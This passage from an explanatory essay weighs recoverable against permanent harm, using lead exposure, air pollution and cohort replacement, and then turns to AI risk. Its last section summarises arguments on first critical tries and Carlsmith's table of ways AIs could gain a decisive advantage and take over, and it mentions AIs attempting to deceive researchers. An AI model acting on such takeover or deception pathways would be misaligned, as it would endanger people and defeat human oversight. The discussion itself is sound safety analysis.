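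The trial also leaves open whether earlier treatment would work. The children were two years old on average when they joined, and many had probably been taking in lead since they could crawl. The trial did not include children with blood lead below 20 µg/dL, the range that almost all exposed American children fall in today. It also left out children with 45 µg/dL or more, because they needed treatment at once. Chelation has a much better record in severe poisoning, where doctors credit older drugs with greatly reducing deaths from lead's effects on the brain. The researchers cleaned nearly every home, so they could not test whether cleaning helped.

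### Lead in the blood and lead in the brain

Removing lead from the blood may leave much of it in the brain. Smith and Strupp (2023), in *Animal Models of Childhood Exposure to Lead or Manganese*, point out that in rats and monkeys, brain lead falls much less than blood lead after treatment with succimer. Doctors can't measure lead in a living child's brain, so a low blood lead level after treatment can be misleading.

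Stangle, Smith and colleagues, from the same group, had tested what happens when the drug does reduce brain lead. In *Succimer Chelation Improves Learning, Attention, and Arousal Regulation in Lead-Exposed Rats* (2006), they gave young rats lead for their first 30 days, then succimer or plain apple juice for three weeks. Tests of learning and attention began ten days later and continued for about eight months.

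Moderately exposed rats that drank only the juice learned slowly, but those given succimer learned as well as unexposed rats. The drug helped highly exposed rats less. It stopped them from overreacting to their own mistakes, but they still learned slowly and acted impulsively. This may be because succimer lowered the lead in their brains only to the level in untreated, moderately exposed rats. So in rats, some of the impairment came from lead that was still in the brain, or could at least be reversed by removing that lead soon after exposure.

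Succimer also harmed rats that had never been exposed to lead. It impaired their learning and attention about as much as the higher lead dose did in other rats, and the effects lasted. Smith and Strupp report that the US National Institutes of Health permanently halted a trial of the drug in children with autism because of this result.

Even a drug that cleared all the lead from a child's brain would leave behind any wiring that the lead had already altered.

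### Did scores rise as lead fell?

Blood lead fell by about 14 µg/dL in both groups of the toddler trial over three years, mostly for reasons other than the drug. Liu and colleagues therefore asked whether test scores had improved most in the children whose lead fell furthest. In the placebo group, scores improved by 4 points more for every 10 µg/dL that lead fell. In the succimer group, the difference was only 0.8 points and could easily have been due to chance.

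If lowering lead improved thinking, it should have done so however the lead was removed. Liu and colleagues suspect that the parents' behavior explains the pattern. Some families might respond to a worrying blood test by cleaning thoroughly and by reading and playing more with the child. Lead would then fall and scores would rise, without one causing the other. In the succimer group, the drug would have obscured this link. They concluded that their data do not show that lead's effects are reversible.

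Their explanation is plausible, but the true difference between the groups could be zero, because the two estimates differ by 3.2 points per 10 µg/dL with a standard error of about 1.8. Earlier observational studies are also inconclusive. In New York, the children whose lead levels fell most over six months improved most, but an Australian study with a longer follow-up found only small and inconsistent gains.

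### Stimulating surroundings

Another approach is to stimulate the brain instead of removing the lead. *Environmental enrichment reverses cognitive and molecular deficits induced by developmental lead exposure* (Guilarte, Toscano and colleagues, 2003) describes rats that were exposed to lead early in life, some of which were then raised in large cages with toys, tunnels, platforms and a running wheel. The rats in these cages learned to find their way around better than exposed rats kept alone in ordinary cages. A later account of the work, *Environmental enrichment* (Guilarte, Toscano and McGlothan, 2004), reports that they did as well as unexposed rats raised in the same enriched surroundings.

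Enrichment also changed the rats' brains. Lead had reduced the activity of a gene for part of the NMDA receptor, the protein that lead blocks, and enrichment reversed this. It also switched on a gene for a growth factor that helps nerve cells survive and form connections.

A rat alone in a cage is badly deprived, so this experiment may partly show that isolation makes lead's effects worse. Singh, Singh and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Altered genome-wide hippocampal gene expression profiles following early life lead exposure* (2022). Their rats lived either three to a plain cage or six to a larger, enriched cage with toys and nesting material. The lead dose was also much more realistic, typically producing blood levels of about 5 µg/dL. Exposed rats in the plain cages had trouble remembering that a tone had preceded a shock, but those in the enriched cages remembered as well as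 unexposed rats in the same kind of cage.

Lead changed the activity of 3,513 genes in part of the hippocampus in rats kept in plain cages, but Singh and colleagues found no gene whose activity differed between exposed and unexposed rats in enriched cages. They examined only three rats per group, so they could have missed small differences, though three per group was enough to detect thousands of differences in the plain cages.

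These results are impressive but limited. The rats moved to better cages as soon as the exposure ended, at three weeks old, and none of the experiments tested whether moving them in middle age would help. A later study, *Influences of quality of maternal care and environmental enrichment on associative memory*, concludes more cautiously that enrichment may "at least partially reverse" the harm, and it also used only one kind of memory test. It is also unclear what the equivalent of a better cage would be for a child who already has toys, friends and a school.

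### Help for exposed children

In Charlotte, North Carolina, health officials offered help to children whose blood lead levels tested at 10 µg/dL or higher twice. Their families received advice on nutrition and avoiding lead, a home inspection, and a referral to lead removal services. Some children also had medical checks, and those with higher levels could get more intensive treatment.

*Life after Lead* (Billings and Schnepel, 2018) used the two-test rule to compare children who tested above the threshold twice with children whose first test was above it and whose second was just below. The two groups were similar in other recorded respects, but only the first qualified for help. The study followed children born between 1990 and 1997 through school and arrest records (*New Evidence on the Effectiveness of Early Interventions for Children*, Chicago Policy Review, 2019).

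The children who qualified for help did better, even though they had probably taken in more lead. deBoer's *Study of the Week* reports that they scored 0.117 standard deviations higher on an index of school performance, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. They also did 0.184 standard deviations better on an index of antisocial behaviour, which included suspensions and arrests. The help cost about $5,300 per child.

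Billings and Schnepel conclude that intervention can largely reverse the harm associated with early exposure. The behaviour result partly supports this. The school result is less convincing, because it rests on about 300 children and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. It is also small, at 0.117 standard deviations. On an IQ scale that would be 1.8 points, less than half the 3.9-point gap between children with 2.4 and 10 µg/dL on the pooled curve. School results and IQ are different measures, but deBoer's description of the gains as modest seems fairer than "largely reversed".

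The study also cannot distinguish recovery from prevention. If the parents of a two-year-old learn that their windowsills are shedding lead, they may spare the child several more years of exposure. That child will do better than one who keeps swallowing lead dust, even if none of the existing damage heals.

Other American children have received help with learning rather than with lead exposure. New York City offers therapy and family training to children under three with developmental problems. *Early intervention services for children exposed to lead* (Munsell and Gipsman, 2022) summarises a study of about 11,000 children with blood lead levels of at least 4 µg/dL. In third grade, those who had received these services scored 0.07 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.10 higher in English than similar children who had not. The researchers matched the children on family background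 and other records, but parents who secure these services may also help their children in ways the records don't show.

In *Does Special Education in Elementary and Middle School Mitigate the Effects of...*, Klemick, Shadbegian and colleagues (2025) studied older children in North Carolina. They compared pupils who had entered special education with pupils who would enter it later, so parents differ less in this study. Each year of special education raised scores by about four percentile points in mathematics and five in reading. The gains were about two points when the comparison also included pupils who never needed special education.

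Pupils who started earlier gained more in mathematics. Those who started in fourth grade were two points ahead that year and seven points ahead by the end of seventh grade, while those who started in seventh grade made no clear gain.

Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Klemick and colleagues count three that measured cognition or behaviour, and none found a significant improvement. One tested succimer, one fortified biscuits and one safer homes. But none tested extra teaching, which has the best evidence among the non-randomised studies.

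### Repair or compensation?

Better scores can come from repair, which restores the function that lead damaged, or from compensation, which helps a person do well despite the damage. Glasses are an example of compensation, because they let a short-sighted child read the blackboard without changing the child's eyes.

Teaching can help a child whose injury never heals, so special education could raise exposed children's scores even if lead's effects were irreversible. Klemick and colleagues argue that it could not. A better test is whether special education closes the gap between exposed and unexposed children who both receive it. In North Carolina it did not, because it raised scores by about the same amount at every lead level up to 9 µg/dL. We would expect this if special education compensated for the injury without reversing it.

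Suppose a girl would have scored 100 on a school test without lead, lead lowered her score by three points, and special education adds four points to anyone's score. With special education she scores 101. An unexposed girl with the same help would score 104, so the three-point gap remains. But without lead she might never have qualified for special education, in which case she would have scored 100. Her 101 therefore counts as individual recovery, at least on this test. It took years of extra teaching, which Klemick and colleagues estimate costs about $150,000 over a pupil's whole time at school.

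Special education may raise test scores enough to offset the average loss from lead exposure. Klemick and colleagues cite estimates that a blood lead level of 9 µg/dL lowers scores by 1.5 to 2.5 percentile points on average, and by about twice as much among the weakest pupils. The gains from special education are about the same size, at two to five points. It is unknown whether these gains last into adulthood or extend to abilities that school tests do not measure.

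The rat studies come closer to showing repair. Enrichment closed the gap between exposed and unexposed rats in the same kind of cage, and gene activity returned to normal. The extra growth factor that Guilarte and colleagues found looks more like compensation, because enrichment did not raise it in unexposed rats. Neither team showed that connections lost in early life had grown back. In New York, children with more lead generally benefited more. This could be a sign of repair in people, or it could mean that children who were further behind had more room to improve.

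All of these children were still at school. No trial has tested a way to restore abilities in people who, like the Dunedin participants, still had a childhood loss in middle age. The evidence that their loss is permanent is that it has lasted and nobody has found a way to reverse it.

### Lungs and dirty air

Some effects of air pollution ease when the air improves. Adults lose lung function as they age, and polluted air speeds up the loss. The Swiss SAPALDIA study tested more than 9,000 adults in eight communities in 1991 and most of them again in 2002, while the air was getting cleaner. In 2007, Downs and colleagues reported that lung function declined more slowly in people whose air had improved more. A fall of 10 micrograms per cubic metre in PM10, airborne particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across, went with a 9 percent slower yearly decline in the amount of air a person could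 blow out in one second.

For an adult who would otherwise lose 35 millilitres a year, that means losing about 32. Over 11 years the difference adds up to about 35 millilitres, or roughly 1 percent of a typical adult's capacity. The same people were tested twice, so unlike a change in a national average, the result cannot come from healthier people replacing sicker ones. Their lungs declined more slowly but did not return to the condition they would have been in if the air had always been clean.

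Infants may fare worse. In December 1952, smog from coal fires covered London for five days and killed thousands of people. In 2016, Bharadwaj and colleagues studied survivors using a survey in which older people in England recalled their childhood illnesses. They compared people who had been babies in London during the smog with those born there at other times or born elsewhere. Exposure in the first year of life raised the chance of childhood asthma by about 20 percentage points, with an interval from 3 to 36.

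The smog lasted less than a week, so continuing irritation cannot explain asthma years later. The smog more likely disturbed lungs or immune systems that were still developing. The evidence that the harm lasted into adulthood is weaker. The estimated increase in adult asthma was about 10 percentage points, but the confidence interval included zero. The study also relied on people's memories of illnesses from half a century before.

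### What decides whether a person can recover

Whether people recover depends more on what the pollutant did to their bodies than on how quickly it left the air. London's smog cleared in days, but some of the babies who breathed it may have had asthma for years.

| Kind of harm | Example | After exposure ends | What treatment can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing irritation | Particles in adult lungs | The damage slows or stops | Relieve symptoms and protect the function that is left |
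| A missed stage of development | Lead in a toddler's brain | The stage does not come again | Teach and support the child, preferably early |
| A mutation | Ultraviolet damage to skin | The altered cells remain | Find and remove tumours, and prevent further mutations |
| A stored dose | Lead in bone | The body keeps releasing it | Remove some of it, or slow its release |
| Death | Victims of the 1952 smog | Nothing changes | Nothing |

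Doctors have the most time to act when the harm is a mutation. Many of the skin cancers that ozone loss will cause have yet to appear, so doctors can still prevent most of them from killing anyone. Removing a squamous cell carcinoma or a thin melanoma before it spreads usually cures it, which is one reason the American projections include only about one extra death for every 200 extra cancers. But surgery does not repair the surrounding skin, which has had much the same exposure to the sun and may produce another tumour.

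People can also lower their risk by more than ozone loss raised it. Under the formula in EPA's model, ozone loss will raise the risk of squamous cell carcinoma at 75 by about 5 percent for the woman from the busy road. If she halves her time in the sun from the age of 60, her lifetime dose at 75 will be 10 percent lower, which multiplies her risk by 0.9^2.6, a fall of about 24 percent. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the formula gives late exposure as much weight as early exposure. This is compensation again, since the mutations from her childhood remain and she has to spend less time in the sun to make up for them.

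Lead stored in bone is hard to treat because the bone replaces some of the lead that the drug succimer clears from the blood. Slowing the release from bone may be more practical. Calcium supplements, for example, seemed to reduce the lead reaching pregnant women's blood. This leaves more lead in the skeleton but keeps it away from the organs it can harm.

One person can have several of these injuries at once. The woman from the busy road has lead in her bones, mutations in her skin and perhaps a brain that developed differently because of lead. Her doctor can check her skin and try to slow her bone loss, but has no treatment for the five IQ points she may have lost.

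## How can a population recover when its injured members do not?

A population can recover from a permanent injury because injured people eventually die and people without the injury are born. This process, cohort replacement, can return a country's average IQ to where it would have been without lead, even if nobody exposed to lead ever regains a point. The replacement has already begun in the United States. In 2015, the average IQ there was an estimated 2.6 points lower because of lead, and the same researchers project a deficit of 2.0 points by 2030.

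### A model of cohort replacement

Imagine a country where the same number of people are born every year and everyone dies at 80. At any time it has 80 birth cohorts of equal size. For 30 years, a pollutant permanently takes 4 IQ points from everyone born, and nobody born before or after loses anything. The average deficit is then

4 × (injured cohorts still alive) / 80.

When the exposure ends, there are 30 injured cohorts, so the average deficit is 4 × 30 / 80 = 1.5 points. The oldest injured people are 30 and have 50 years left to live, so the average deficit stays at 1.5 points for 50 years. After that, one injured cohort dies each year, and the average deficit falls by 0.05 points a year until none are left.

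| Years since exposure ended | Injured cohorts alive | Average deficit, everyone | Average deficit, children under 10 | Deficit of each injured survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 30 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 30 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 65 | 15 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nobody left |

The last column never improves. The country recovers completely between the 50th and 80th years because the injured people die during that time.

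In a real country people die at different ages, so the average starts to improve sooner and does so more smoothly. It also improves sooner if the injury shortens lives. If the injured people in the model died at 70, the average would begin to recover after 40 years instead of 50 and finish after 70 instead of 80. Lead probably shortens lives, mainly through heart disease, so a quick recovery in the average could partly reflect worse harm.

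### Why children's blood lead improves first

Children's blood lead responds to changes in pollution much faster than average IQ does because it measures current exposure. Among American children aged one to five, average blood lead fell from 14.9 µg/dL in 1976 to 1.7 in 2006 (Gould 2009, *Childhood Lead Poisoning*). The number with at least 10 µg/dL fell from 13.5 million to 174,000.

As in New Orleans, those figures describe different children. The toddlers of 1976 had all outgrown the survey's age group by the early 1980s.

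The same thing happens when researchers convert blood lead into IQ. *Intelligence gain and social cost savings attributable to environmental lead exposure reduction*, a Belgian study, used blood tests of adolescents in Flanders to estimate a loss of 94,280 IQ points per 100,000 adolescents in 2003–2004 and 14,993 in 2008–2009. The average loss fell from 0.94 points to 0.15, but the "gain" in the title went to younger people. The adolescents of 2003–2004 are now in their late thirties, and the later survey provides no evidence that they regained the points they lost.

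### How researchers reached 824 million lost points

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates a total loss of 824 million IQ points. The calculation required early-childhood blood lead levels for nearly everyone alive in the United States in 2015, but the country had no good national survey of blood lead before 1976.

For 1976 to 2016, the researchers used national surveys that had tested the blood lead of 11,616 young children, and sorted the children into seven ranges. For 1940 to 1975, they estimated the share of children in each range from US leaded gasoline use, with equations fitted to data from 1976 to 1993. They then multiplied the shares by the number of people from each cohort who were still alive. Finally, they assigned each range an IQ loss, using the curve that Lanphear and colleagues had derived from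 pooled childhood cohorts and Gould had divided into ranges.

For example, nearly 3 million people born between 1966 and 1975 had at least 30 µg/dL as young children. They lost an estimated 7.4 points each, or roughly 21 million points together. Adding up the losses for every range and cohort gives the total.

More than 170 million people, 53.5 percent of the population, had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL in early childhood, the level at which CDC recommended follow-up in 2015. This is a strict standard to apply to the past, because by 2007–2010 only 2.6 percent of young American children reached it (Wheeler and Brown 2013, *Blood Lead Levels in Children Aged 1–5 Years*).

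| Born | Age in 2015 | Share above 5 µg/dL in early childhood |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1945 | 70–74 | 51% |
| 1951–1955 | 60–64 | 90% |
| 1966–1970 | 45–49 | 100% |
| 1971–1975 | 40–44 | 100% |
| 1981–1985 | 30–34 | 73% |
| 1991–1995 | 20–24 | 24% |
| 2011–2015 | 0–4 | 1% |

People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. Those born between 1971 and 1975 lost 5.7, and those born between 1961 and 1965 lost 4.8. People born in these 15 years made up a fifth of the population in 2015 but accounted for about 42 percent of the lost points. The woman from the busy road was born in 1970, so her five-point loss would be slightly below the average for her cohort.

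Exposure also differed by race, which a national average does not show. In the survey of 1976 to 1980, Black children aged three to five averaged 20.8 µg/dL and White children 14.9. On the pooled curve, that difference corresponds to about 0.9 IQ points.

McFarland and colleagues project that the total will fall from 824 million points to 709 million by 2030. The average deficit will fall faster, from 2.6 points to 2.0, because the population will also grow. If the total stayed the same, population growth alone would lower the average to about 2.4. The rest of the decline comes from the deaths of exposed people, and the total would not fall if it still counted them.

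This projection assumes that the losses are permanent, so it is not evidence that they are. That evidence has to come from studies that retest the same people, such as the Dunedin study.

### The same method applied to mental illness

The same three researchers later estimated lead's effect on mental health in *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population* (McFarland, Reuben and Hauer, 2025; first published online in December 2024). They combined the blood lead estimates with published associations between lead and psychiatric symptoms. They used a scale of overall liability to mental illness, on which higher scores are worse. It has an average of 100 and the same spread as IQ.

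They estimate that by 2015 lead had added 602 million points on this scale, or about 1.9 per person, and 151 million mental disorders. The second figure counts disorders rather than patients, since one person can have several. People born between 1966 and 1986 fared worst. Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024) explains that leaded gasoline use rose quickly in the early 1960s and peaked in the 1970s.

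These totals are less certain than the one for IQ. McFarland and colleagues say they assume the published associations are causal. According to Popular Science's *Childhood leaded gasoline exposure damaged Americans’ mental health*, they collected no new data and scaled up results from a handful of small studies to the whole country. Lanphear, whose curve underlies the IQ estimate, told the magazine that McFarland's team had presented the data fairly.

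The Dunedin Study gives an idea of how imprecise such associations are. *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits* reports that each extra 5 µg/dL of blood lead at age 11 was associated with a score 1.49 points higher on a similar scale, with an interval from 0.22 to 2.77. If the national total were equally uncertain, it could be anywhere from about 90 million to 1.1 billion points. The separate results are also hard to reconcile, because symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by an estimated 0.64 standard deviations, five times as much as overall liability, even though they are a large part of what overall liability measures.

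### How reliable is the IQ total?

McFarland and colleagues give the total as 824,097,690, which suggests far more precision than the method allows. Four problems deserve attention.

About 116 million of the 170 million people above 5 µg/dL were born before 1976, so their blood lead levels are predictions. The gasoline equation for that threshold fits the later data closely, but it rests on few independent measurements because there were no national surveys between 1980 and 1988. Other sources of lead, such as paint and food cans, were also declining while gasoline lead fell, so the equation's estimate of gasoline's effect may include some of theirs. The equation could give levels that are too low for the 1940s, when there was less leaded gasoline but plenty of lead paint.

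The prediction is much more reliable for the worst-hit cohorts. The 1976–1980 survey included children born from the early 1970s, and *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8 percent of the young children tested had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL. McFarland and colleagues also note that in other countries, blood lead rose with gasoline lead about as much as it later fell.

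Lanphear and colleagues based their curve relating blood lead to IQ mainly on blood taken at about ages five to seven, when the children's lead had fallen to roughly half its toddler peak. McFarland and colleagues applied the curve to blood taken between ages one and four. On this curve, doubling blood lead lowers IQ by 1.9 points, so the mismatch in ages could inflate an exposed person's estimated loss by up to about that much. The real error is probably smaller, since Lanphear and colleagues got similar results with blood from early childhood.

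The slope matters more. They estimated a loss of 6.9 points (interval 4.2 to 9.4) between 2.4 and 30 µg/dL. If the national total scales in proportion to the slope, that interval alone would put the total between about 500 million and 1.1 billion. The lower slope that Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues estimated after adjusting for publication bias would put it near 550 million.

The estimated loss of 824 million points compares the Americans of 2015 with how they would have been with almost no lead in childhood, which nobody can observe. The estimate covers childhood lead in general, because blood surveys pick up lead from paint, pipes and food as well as exhaust. The gasoline equation implies that 13 percent of children would have exceeded 5 µg/dL without any leaded gasoline. Banning leaded gasoline in 1925 would have prevented most of the loss, but not all of it.

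Americans' average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade over the same decades, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Someone who looked only at the averages would have seen no sign of a loss. If scores would have risen by 13 points without lead, and lead took away 4, the average would still have risen by 9.

The case that lead lowered scores depends on comparisons between more and less exposed people in the same generation, which provide good evidence. National trends cannot settle the question, because schooling, nutrition and family size changed too. The records would look the same if lead had done nothing and scores were always going to rise by 9 points.

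After accounting for these problems, the most plausible total is in the hundreds of millions of points. The problems do not undermine the conclusion that the loss was widespread and heaviest among people born around 1970.

### Does it make sense to add up IQ points?

The argument for adding up individual effects is that an effect that is trivial for each child can be serious for a country. *Brain Tax* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes how researchers often call a chemical's effect clinically insignificant because they are thinking of a single patient.

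Economists add up IQ points because they can put a price on them. Gould valued each point at $17,815 in lifetime earnings, in 2006 dollars, so 824 million points would be worth almost $15 trillion.

That sum is doubtful because IQ is a ranking. If only one person loses five points, they may miss out on a job to someone who scored higher. But if a whole generation loses five points, its members keep the same rank relative to each other, and somebody still gets the job. They may all do their jobs less well, which is a real loss, but wage differences between individuals are a poor guide to its size.

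Test designers set the IQ scale so that scores form a bell curve, and a point doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of ability everywhere on it. A drop from 73 to 70 may therefore do a different amount of harm than a drop from 133 to 130. The drop to 70 could leave someone unable to manage money without help.

A total also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. If 318 million people each lose 2.6 points, the total is about the same as if 27 million each lose 30. Most people would consider the second case much worse. The American loss is closer to the first, since people who had at least 30 µg/dL in childhood account for only about 4 percent of it.

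Summed points are useful for comparing pollutants or policies if the losses are of similar size and fall on similar people. They are a very poor measure of how badly anyone was hurt, and the average loss in each cohort is more informative.

### What a small shift does to the lowest scores

The number of people with very low scores is easier to interpret than a sum of points. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and everyone loses *d* points from an average of 100, the share below 70 is

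Φ((*d* − 30) / 15),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its average. For the cohorts born between 1966 and 1970, *d* is 5.9, so *z* is −1.61 and the share is 5.4 percent.

| Loss for everyone | Share below 70 | Share above 130 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 points | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| 4 points | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| 5.9 points | 5.4% | 0.8% |

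Those cohorts included 20.8 million Americans in 2015. On this calculation, lead put about 650,000 more of them below an IQ of 70 and left 300,000 fewer above 130. If the 650,000 need extra help, most will need it until around 2050, long after the country's children have stopped showing any effect.

The calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount. Klemick and colleagues cite estimates for American pupils suggesting that weak pupils lose about twice as much as the average pupil. If so, more people would have fallen below 70 than calculated. The bell curve is also least accurate at its ends, where genetic conditions and birth injuries add to the number of very low scores. The increase in scores below 70 would not appear on a test calibrated to this generation.

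### Where exposure continues

Cohort replacement improves the average only where newborn children escape the exposure, and in much of the world they do not. Hürriyet Daily News' *WHO urges action on lead poisoning dangers* (2026) reports a World Health Organization (WHO) figure of 815 million children, more than one in three, with at least 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood. That is almost five times the number of Americans McFarland and colleagues place above that level.

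WHO's *Technical package on lead poisoning prevention* (2026) reports that children's blood lead is three times as high in low- and middle-income countries as in wealthy ones. Children now take in lead from sources such as paint, cookware, cosmetics, spices and the informal recycling of car batteries, and car exhaust is no longer the main source. Global Issues' *WHO urges faster action to end lead exposure which kills 3.5 million* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the world's countries have confirmed that they have binding legal controls on lead paint.

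The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a US research centre, attributes more than 3.5 million deaths in 2023 to lead, mostly from heart disease and stroke. It also attributes the loss of 71.5 million years of healthy life to lead. WHO's *Lead poisoning* (2026) reports both figures and says that about 90 percent of the deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries.

Estimates of lead deaths have changed a great deal. For 2019, IHME attributed 850,000 deaths to high blood pressure caused by lead, while Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana put the total at nearly 5.5 million. WYSO (2023), a US public radio station, reports that Larsen and Sánchez-Triana included other routes to heart disease, such as hardening of the arteries, and extrapolated from a model based on American data. Lead deaths almost certainly did not quadruple between 2019 and 2023, so a change in method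 must explain most of the rise in IHME's figure.

The higher death toll estimates depend on a strong assumption about risk. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, Larsen and Sánchez-Triana assume that people with a blood lead level of about 5 µg/dL, the average in poorer countries, are 50 percent more likely to die of cardiovascular disease, with an interval from 10 to 90 percent. A toll in the millions is plausible, but the interval also allows a much lower one.

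In the countries with the most lead, generational change has not yet begun to help the population recover, because the children replacing exposed adults are exposed too. Even if all exposure ended tomorrow, many of the 815 million children already exposed would still be alive in the 2090s.

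## By what standard is an AI failure called recoverable?

In debates about AI risk, a failure usually counts as recoverable if humanity survives it, keeps control and can try again, whatever happened to the people it hurt. Leaded gasoline and CFCs were recoverable failures by this standard. Laws and company policies mostly set their thresholds at a number of casualties or an amount of money, and few of their tests depend on whether an injured person can recover.

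### Bets that society survived

The blogger Scott Alexander made the argument from past pollution in a 2023 essay that treats each new technology as a bet. He lists leaded gasoline and CFCs among the losing bets, from which society "(mostly) recovered". He thinks technology as a whole has been a great bet, but AI worries him because it might destroy the world, and a gambler should never stake everything on one bet, however good the odds.

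He bases this on the Kelly criterion, a rule for people who bet repeatedly. For a bet that pays even money, the rule is to stake the fraction

2*p* − 1

of what you have, where *p* is the chance of winning. With a 75 percent chance of winning, that is half. Someone who wins eight of ten such bets, the most likely number, ends up with 1.5^8 × 0.5^2, or about 6.4 times the starting money. Someone who stakes everything every time has a better average result, about 58 times the starting money. But that average comes from a 6 percent chance of ending up with 1,024 times as much, and the other 94 percent of the time they end up with nothing.

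On this view, humanity lost part of its stake to leaded gasoline and would lose all of it to an AI that killed everyone. One reply is that AI development is a series of bets. Companies release many systems, most of which could go badly wrong without humanity losing everything, and the Kelly rule favours continuing to make such bets while the odds are good. That reply works only if none of the later bets risks the whole stake.

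The comparison with gambling also leaves out who loses. A gambler who loses $50 today and wins $60 tomorrow is $10 better off, but when a society loses one bet and wins the next, the winnings may go to different people. Society as a whole can recover while some of the people in it stay injured. The hypothetical woman from the busy road lost five IQ points to lead. A later medical invention might well help her live longer, but it would not give her those points back.

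How long a mistake lasted also doesn't matter for Alexander's purposes. The United States banned leaded gasoline for cars in 1996, but it would also count as having recovered if it had done so in 1965. A ban in 1965 would have spared Americans born between 1966 and 1970 much of the estimated 5.9 IQ points they each lost on average.

### The engineer behind both pollutants

The American engineer Thomas Midgley developed leaded gasoline and later helped develop CFCs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell his story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods.

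They use Midgley to make a point about denial. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes their claim that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored. In an online supplement to the book, *Making Sense of the Death Race* (2025), they add that Midgley poisoned himself with the same lead he insisted was safe. This is part of their answer to the objection that nobody would build ASI if it would kill its own developers. They also mention Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. His apprentice went on to develop better safety precautions, so rocketry recovered from the accident that killed him.

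Midgley's story shows that an expert can be wrong about a danger even when his own health is at stake. It is weak evidence that AI developers are wrong, because anyone looking for examples of misplaced confidence will find them. The parallel is also imperfect, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Midgley denied the danger, but several heads of AI companies admit that AI is dangerous. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent.

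Yudkowsky and Soares compare that figure with the standards of bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. They write that any sane engineer would find a bridge unacceptable if it had a 10 to 25 percent chance of killing a single person, so by that standard one death is a failure. The rest of their argument is about the death of everyone, but a disaster could fall far short of that and still be much worse than any bridge collapse.

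### What makes a try critical?

The first critical try at a task is the first attempt that would leave nobody able to try again if it failed. One such task is aligning a very powerful AI, which means giving it aims that do not lead it to act against people. Yudkowsky (2026) explains the idea in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* using failures from engineering and war.

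In November 1982, NASA sent new software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect an ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one to fix the mistake. Yudkowsky thinks the same could happen with ASI, because any plan for correcting it later might itself fail.

He starts from the fact that researchers can safely experiment only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. A more powerful AI, unlike these, might correctly judge that it could win. He compares testing the weaker AIs to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. What researchers learn from the weaker AIs therefore has to carry over to the stronger one the first time, because if it does not, nobody will be alive to correct the mistake.

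Yudkowsky also notes that the number of attempts depends on whose attempts we are counting. In 1993, NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. A manager who had staked part of a career on that mission had only one try, but humanity had others.

The same reasoning applies to an exposed child. A toddler's brain goes through its early growth only once, so the girl beside the busy road had one chance to grow up in clean air, while humanity tried again with the next generation.

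His example from war falls between the two. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, to stop a German invasion, and in 1940 the German army came through a gap in it. France had no second chance to stop that invasion. The country regained its independence a few years later, but the people killed in the invasion could not be brought back. Whether the failure was irretrievable depends on whether we judge it by the campaign, the country or the people killed.

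The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the idea more exact in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He connects it to a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability of AIs to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Once AIs have that ability, human survival depends on what they choose to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways they could get it.

| Type of advantage | What a takeover would require | How people might prevent it |
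|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs try together | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power at about the same time, each on its own | Hard to prevent, because stopping them from coordinating is not enough |
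| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power over a longer period, each on its own | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent the unilateral kind, and then humanity would never face a first critical try with a single AI. He is less hopeful about coordination, because people may need powerful AIs to defend against other powerful AIs.

He also points out that critical tries are common and usually harmless. When he drinks from a new bottle of water, it could contain a deadly poison, and he would not live to learn from the mistake. He drinks anyway because poison is so unlikely, so a critical try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. The bottle is also a critical try for only one person, and the world would carry on if he died.

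### How much can people learn from smaller failures?

Critics of the single-attempt argument think people will learn a lot before the critical try. In reply to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he expects experiments, including failed ones, to teach researchers a great deal about which methods work. Sam Marks, another researcher, adds that AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers chances to catch them and improve their methods. Carlsmith likewise says people can still learn from "non-existential failures", such as catching an AI in an attempted takeover.

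Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn from earlier AIs but doubts that they will learn enough. NASA had learned from previous probes and tested under conditions that imitated space, and it still lost the Mars Observer. The dispute is therefore about how well lessons from weak AIs apply to strong ones. Historical examples cannot settle it, because some support each side and none involved anything smarter than the people in charge.

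Carlsmith writes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time by practising in situations that are similar enough but less dangerous. His example is the moon landing.

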